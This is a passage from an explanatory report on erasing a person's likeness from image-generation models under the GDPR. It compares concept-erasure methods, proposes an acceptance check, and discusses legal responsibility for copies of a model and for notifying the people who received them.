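| AdvUnlearn | 6% | 0% |
| DES | 6% | 1.2% |
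| TEA | 4% | 0.8% |

The last three methods resist much better than the older ones. The differences among the three mean little, because 4% of 50 pictures is two, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 13%. All three edit the text encoder, and users who download the model can put the original encoder back, so these methods protect the violinist mainly while the model stays on the company's servers.

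It is also uncertain how well these results carry over to newer models. *TEA* reports tests on nudity and art styles for Stable Diffusion 3.5, but not on faces. On that model, the edit cut the success rate of attempts to produce nudity from 42.8% to 7.5%, about a sixth of the original rate. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, it cut the rate from 92.6% to 1.1%, about a hundredth of the original.

The older methods may be weak partly because of how developers trained the edits. In *Unlearn in Context* (2026), ten celebrities remained recognisable after edits with ESD and two other methods, but became unrecognisable when the researchers trained the edits on more varied prompts, using 20 sets for each person.

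Erased concepts can also reappear when somebody trains the edited model further for a harmless purpose, according to earlier research summarised in *Your Unlearning Gives You Away* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026). *TEA* did not test further training, so its low figures apply only to a model left unchanged since the edit. This matters to the violinist because companies regularly adapt a general image generator to a house style or a product range.

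### An acceptance check

There is no standard way to verify an approximate removal (Graßhoff, Hansen and colleagues, *Models in the dark*, Karlstad University, 2026), but a company can assemble a reasonable check from the published experiments. The pass marks below are proposals, and a regulator could fairly ask for stricter ones.

| Part | What the company does | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier test | Repeats every prompt that produced her face, with 1,000 new pictures each | At most 3 matches per 1,000, at a false-match rate of 0.1% |
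| Prompts without her name | Uses descriptions, old captions and nicknames that produced her face before the removal | The same |
| Further training | Trains a copy on unrelated pictures, then repeats the first two parts | The same |
| Similar people | Draws ten people with similar names or faces, 100 pictures each, before and after the removal | Average recognition falls by no more than 5 percentage points |
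| Visible faces | Counts the pictures in which the software finds a face | At least 95% |

The limit of three matches follows from the detection limits given earlier, under which a clean model produces more than three matches in 1.9% of tests. With five prompts, a clean model has about a 9% chance of failing at least one by accident, so the company should repeat a failed prompt once with new pictures and report both results.

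The prompts without her name need a baseline from the model before the removal. *EMMA* (Wei, Nakashima and Garcia, 2025) tested five erasure methods on 50 celebrities and found that even the unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4 failed to draw the right person from a short description 96% of the time. A 97% success rate on such prompts is therefore almost no evidence that a removal method worked. Descriptions are a much better test for objects. MACE suppressed objects in 98.6% of pictures when the prompt named them, but in only 70.5% when the prompt described them at length.

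For the further training, the company should use the kind of pictures its customers would use, such as furniture or landscapes, and none of the violinist. Training on pictures of her would prove little by itself, because any model can learn a new face from a handful of photographs. The company could make that test informative by training one copy on four photographs of her and another on four photographs of a volunteer whose face the model never learned. If the model learns her face much sooner, the weights probably still hold part of it.

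Testing similar people is necessary because the damage may not show up in tests of other people. In tests by Wei and colleagues, erasing a celebrity with ESD barely changed recognition of randomly chosen celebrities, from 78.7% to 78.1%, but lowered recognition of similar celebrities from 82.2% to 68.6%. Recognition of the similar group was 81.4% after UCE and 89.5% after MACE, so limiting the drop to five points is achievable. With 1,000 pictures before and 1,000 after, chance alone would rarely move the average by more than about 3.5 points.

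They also found side effects on pictures from prompts that named no one. Pictures made from neutral prompts such as "a person" were closer to pictures of men than to pictures of women by 0.005 before ESD erased celebrities, and by 0.012 afterward. A company that removes a female violinist could check whether "a violinist" still produces women as often as before.

Requiring visible faces rules out edits that succeed only because the model stops drawing faces. After ESD's edits, a detector found a face in only 66% to 74% of the pictures that should have shown an erased celebrity, compared with at least 96.8% after TEA's edits.

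The company should keep a record that a regulator can follow. The EDPB expects documentation to show who tested a model, when, how and how thoroughly, along with the results. For a likeness, the record should include the exact version of the weights, the prompts, the face-match threshold and any failed attempts. The violinist should get a summary, and the company should repeat the check whenever it trains the model further.

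A company could pass every part of the table and still keep weights from which a determined person could obtain her face. UCE did best of the five methods in the tests by Wei and colleagues, suppressing 99.7% of celebrities by name and the same share by description. On the same base model, the harder recovery test in *TEA* still brought back celebrities erased with UCE in 76% of pictures.

If other people can download the weights, or if the company wants to claim that it has erased her data, the company should also give an independent team full access to the model and have it try to recover her likeness. The team would try equally hard to recover the likenesses of people the model never learned. The removal passes if the team recovers her likeness no more often than those of the other people.

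### Whether hiding counts as erasing

Article 17 of the GDPR obliges a company to erase personal data but does not define erasure. The best precedent for accepting less than full deletion is *Google v CNIL* (2019), in which the Court of Justice ruled on a request to remove links from the search results for a person's name. Google had to remove them from the versions of its search engine for EU member states, with measures that "effectively prevent or, at the very least, seriously discourage" users there from reaching the links through the name. Bogen and colleagues note that the ruling did not necessarily require Google to delete the information from its underlying storage.

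An edit that breaks the link between a name and a face partly resembles this remedy, since the information still exists but the name no longer leads to it. However, a search engine points to pages that others publish, and the person can pursue those publishers separately. The generator company made the weights and holds them, so there is no separate publisher to pursue, and her learned likeness may exist nowhere else.

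Juliussen, Rui and Johansen, whom Graßhoff and colleagues quote, take a much stricter view. They argue that full retraining is the only method with a proven guarantee of removal, and that a person can therefore demand it under Article 17. Graßhoff and colleagues do not go that far, but they see filters as little more than an emergency measure, since the data stay in the model. The French regulator accepts filters when retraining would be disproportionate.

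The EDPB has not said that a filter amounts to erasure. In paragraph 53 of its 2024 opinion, it recognises that measures directed at a model's output may make personal data harder to obtain through queries without affecting direct extraction from the model. Elsewhere in the opinion, it lists output filters, and techniques that try to remove or suppress data after training, among the measures that can help a company pass the balancing test for legitimate interests. A filter used this way reduces the harm from data that the company still holds.

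On this reasoning, the answer for a hosted service depends on what the company did. If it only filters her name, it has not erased anything, even if the filter is a lawful stopgap. If it has edited the weights and an independent team with full access cannot recover her face, the weights probably no longer hold personal data about her. The European test depends on what people could obtain by reasonably likely means, so it does not require mathematical proof that every trace is gone. If the edit withstands ordinary prompts but the team can still recover her face, the company is in much the same position as if it had only used a filter.

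A filter on a company's own website has no effect on copies of the model that people have downloaded. Bogen and colleagues point out that open-weight models cannot carry such safeguards with them, so every developer who builds on one has to add its own. A company that uses another developer's model through a connection it cannot tamper with is in a better position. The EDPB counts the developer's built-in filters when weighing that company's legitimate interests, provided the company cannot circumvent them.

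Suppression would address most of the violinist's complaint if she objects to strangers making degrading pictures of her, but it would not answer a complaint that the company used her photographs without a legal basis. Suppression can also require the company to keep information about her. In an earlier case outside AI, Facebook asked people to upload the intimate pictures they wanted it to block so that it could recognise them.

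Bogen and colleagues expect regulators to accept reasonable efforts, such as deleting the training data and suppressing related output, without imposing heavy fines if something similar still gets through. That seems a sensible standard for a company that tested its removal and recorded the failures, but it would be too generous to one that only checked by typing her name a few times.

### Who is responsible for each copy

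A company that has published a model's weights cannot take them back. Other people may have adapted them, combined them with other models and passed them on. Graßhoff and colleagues call such derived models "models in the dark" when nobody can properly trace them.

They describe a chain from the people who supply data to the people who use the finished service. Legal roles along the chain depend on the facts, because the GDPR assigns them according to who decides why and how to process the data.

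| Link | Usual role | What the violinist can ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier of training pictures | Controller for its own collection | Erasure of her photographs |
| Developer | Controller for the training and for the weights it keeps | Erasure from the training set, and from the weights or a substitute for it |
| Distributor, such as a model-sharing site | Controller or processor, depending on how much it decides about the files | Removal of a file that holds her likeness |
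| Company that adapts the model | Controller for its own version | The same as from the developer, for that version |
| Company that runs the model | Controller if it offers its own service, processor if it acts for a client | Erasure or blocking in that service |
| User | Controller for the prompts and pictures, unless the use is purely personal | Erasure of pictures of her |

A processor handles data on a controller's behalf, so it would normally pass her request to the controller. Since each controller answers for its own processing, a company that adapts the generator cannot refuse her request just because someone else collected her pictures.

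The violinist may not know that the developer exists, because she sees only the service she used. Companies in such chains often know only their direct suppliers and customers. If she complains to the company that runs the service, it may have neither the training data nor the means to edit the weights. It might also argue that it cannot identify her in the model, which can be a ground for refusing under Article 12(2). Graßhoff and colleagues warn that a broad reading of that exception would create a dangerous loophole. The exception should be hard to invoke against the violinist, because she can supply a prompt that produces her face.

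### Telling the recipients

How a developer made the model available determines what it has to do beyond updating its own copy. If it offers the model only as a service, it has one copy to update, and every user gets the new version at once.

If the developer has supplied the weights to particular customers, Article 19 requires it to tell each of them about the erasure, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. The violinist can ask who the recipients are. As Graßhoff and colleagues read the French regulator's guidance, the developer should also send customers the updated model and, if necessary, require them by contract to use only that version. For a four-gigabyte model and 500 customers, that means sending about two terabytes, which is not much of a burden for a software company.

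When a controller has made personal data public, Article 17(2) requires it to take reasonable steps to inform other controllers that the person wants the data erased, taking account of cost and available technology. But a developer that publishes a model on the open web cannot notify people it doesn't know. Meta's Llama language models have passed a billion downloads, so informing everyone who has a copy would be practically impossible. A notice on the download page would reach few people beyond those who return to it.

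Graßhoff and colleagues suggest building an update mechanism into published models, as software makers do, but they see weak enforcement and the cost of moving large files as obstacles. Some users would also refuse an update that reduced what the model could draw. A developer could instead release later versions only under a licence that requires users to replace old ones. That would give it a claim against a company that ignored the notice, but not against an anonymous hobbyist.

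A recipient who installs the update may still have another model, built from the old version, that contains the person's likeness. Realistic Vision 5.1, for example, shares most of Stable Diffusion 1.4's memorised photographs, and correcting Stable Diffusion 1.4 now would not change Realistic Vision. The maintainer of each derived model would have to edit it separately and repeat the acceptance check.

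Releasing an edited model can also expose the person it is meant to protect. Deng and colleagues developed a method that compares edited weights with the originals and identifies, within seconds and without generating any images, which concepts the developer erased and how many. If the company publishes a new version with the violinist's likeness edited out, anyone who kept the old version could discover that she had asked for this, and would then know whose face to try to recover. Combining her request with others offers limited protection, because the method can identify several erased concepts at once. A model trained from scratch without her pictures should be safer, since the method relies on traces that editing leaves in existing weights.

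The company therefore has to weigh the benefit of telling recipients against the attention this draws to her. If the recipients are a few business customers under contract, telling them is probably worthwhile. If the model was released publicly, she may reasonably prefer that the company leave her out of the next full training run without announcing a separate edit, and the company should ask her before it publishes anything. A developer can avoid most of this problem by inviting requests and running the check for everyone who responds before it releases the weights.
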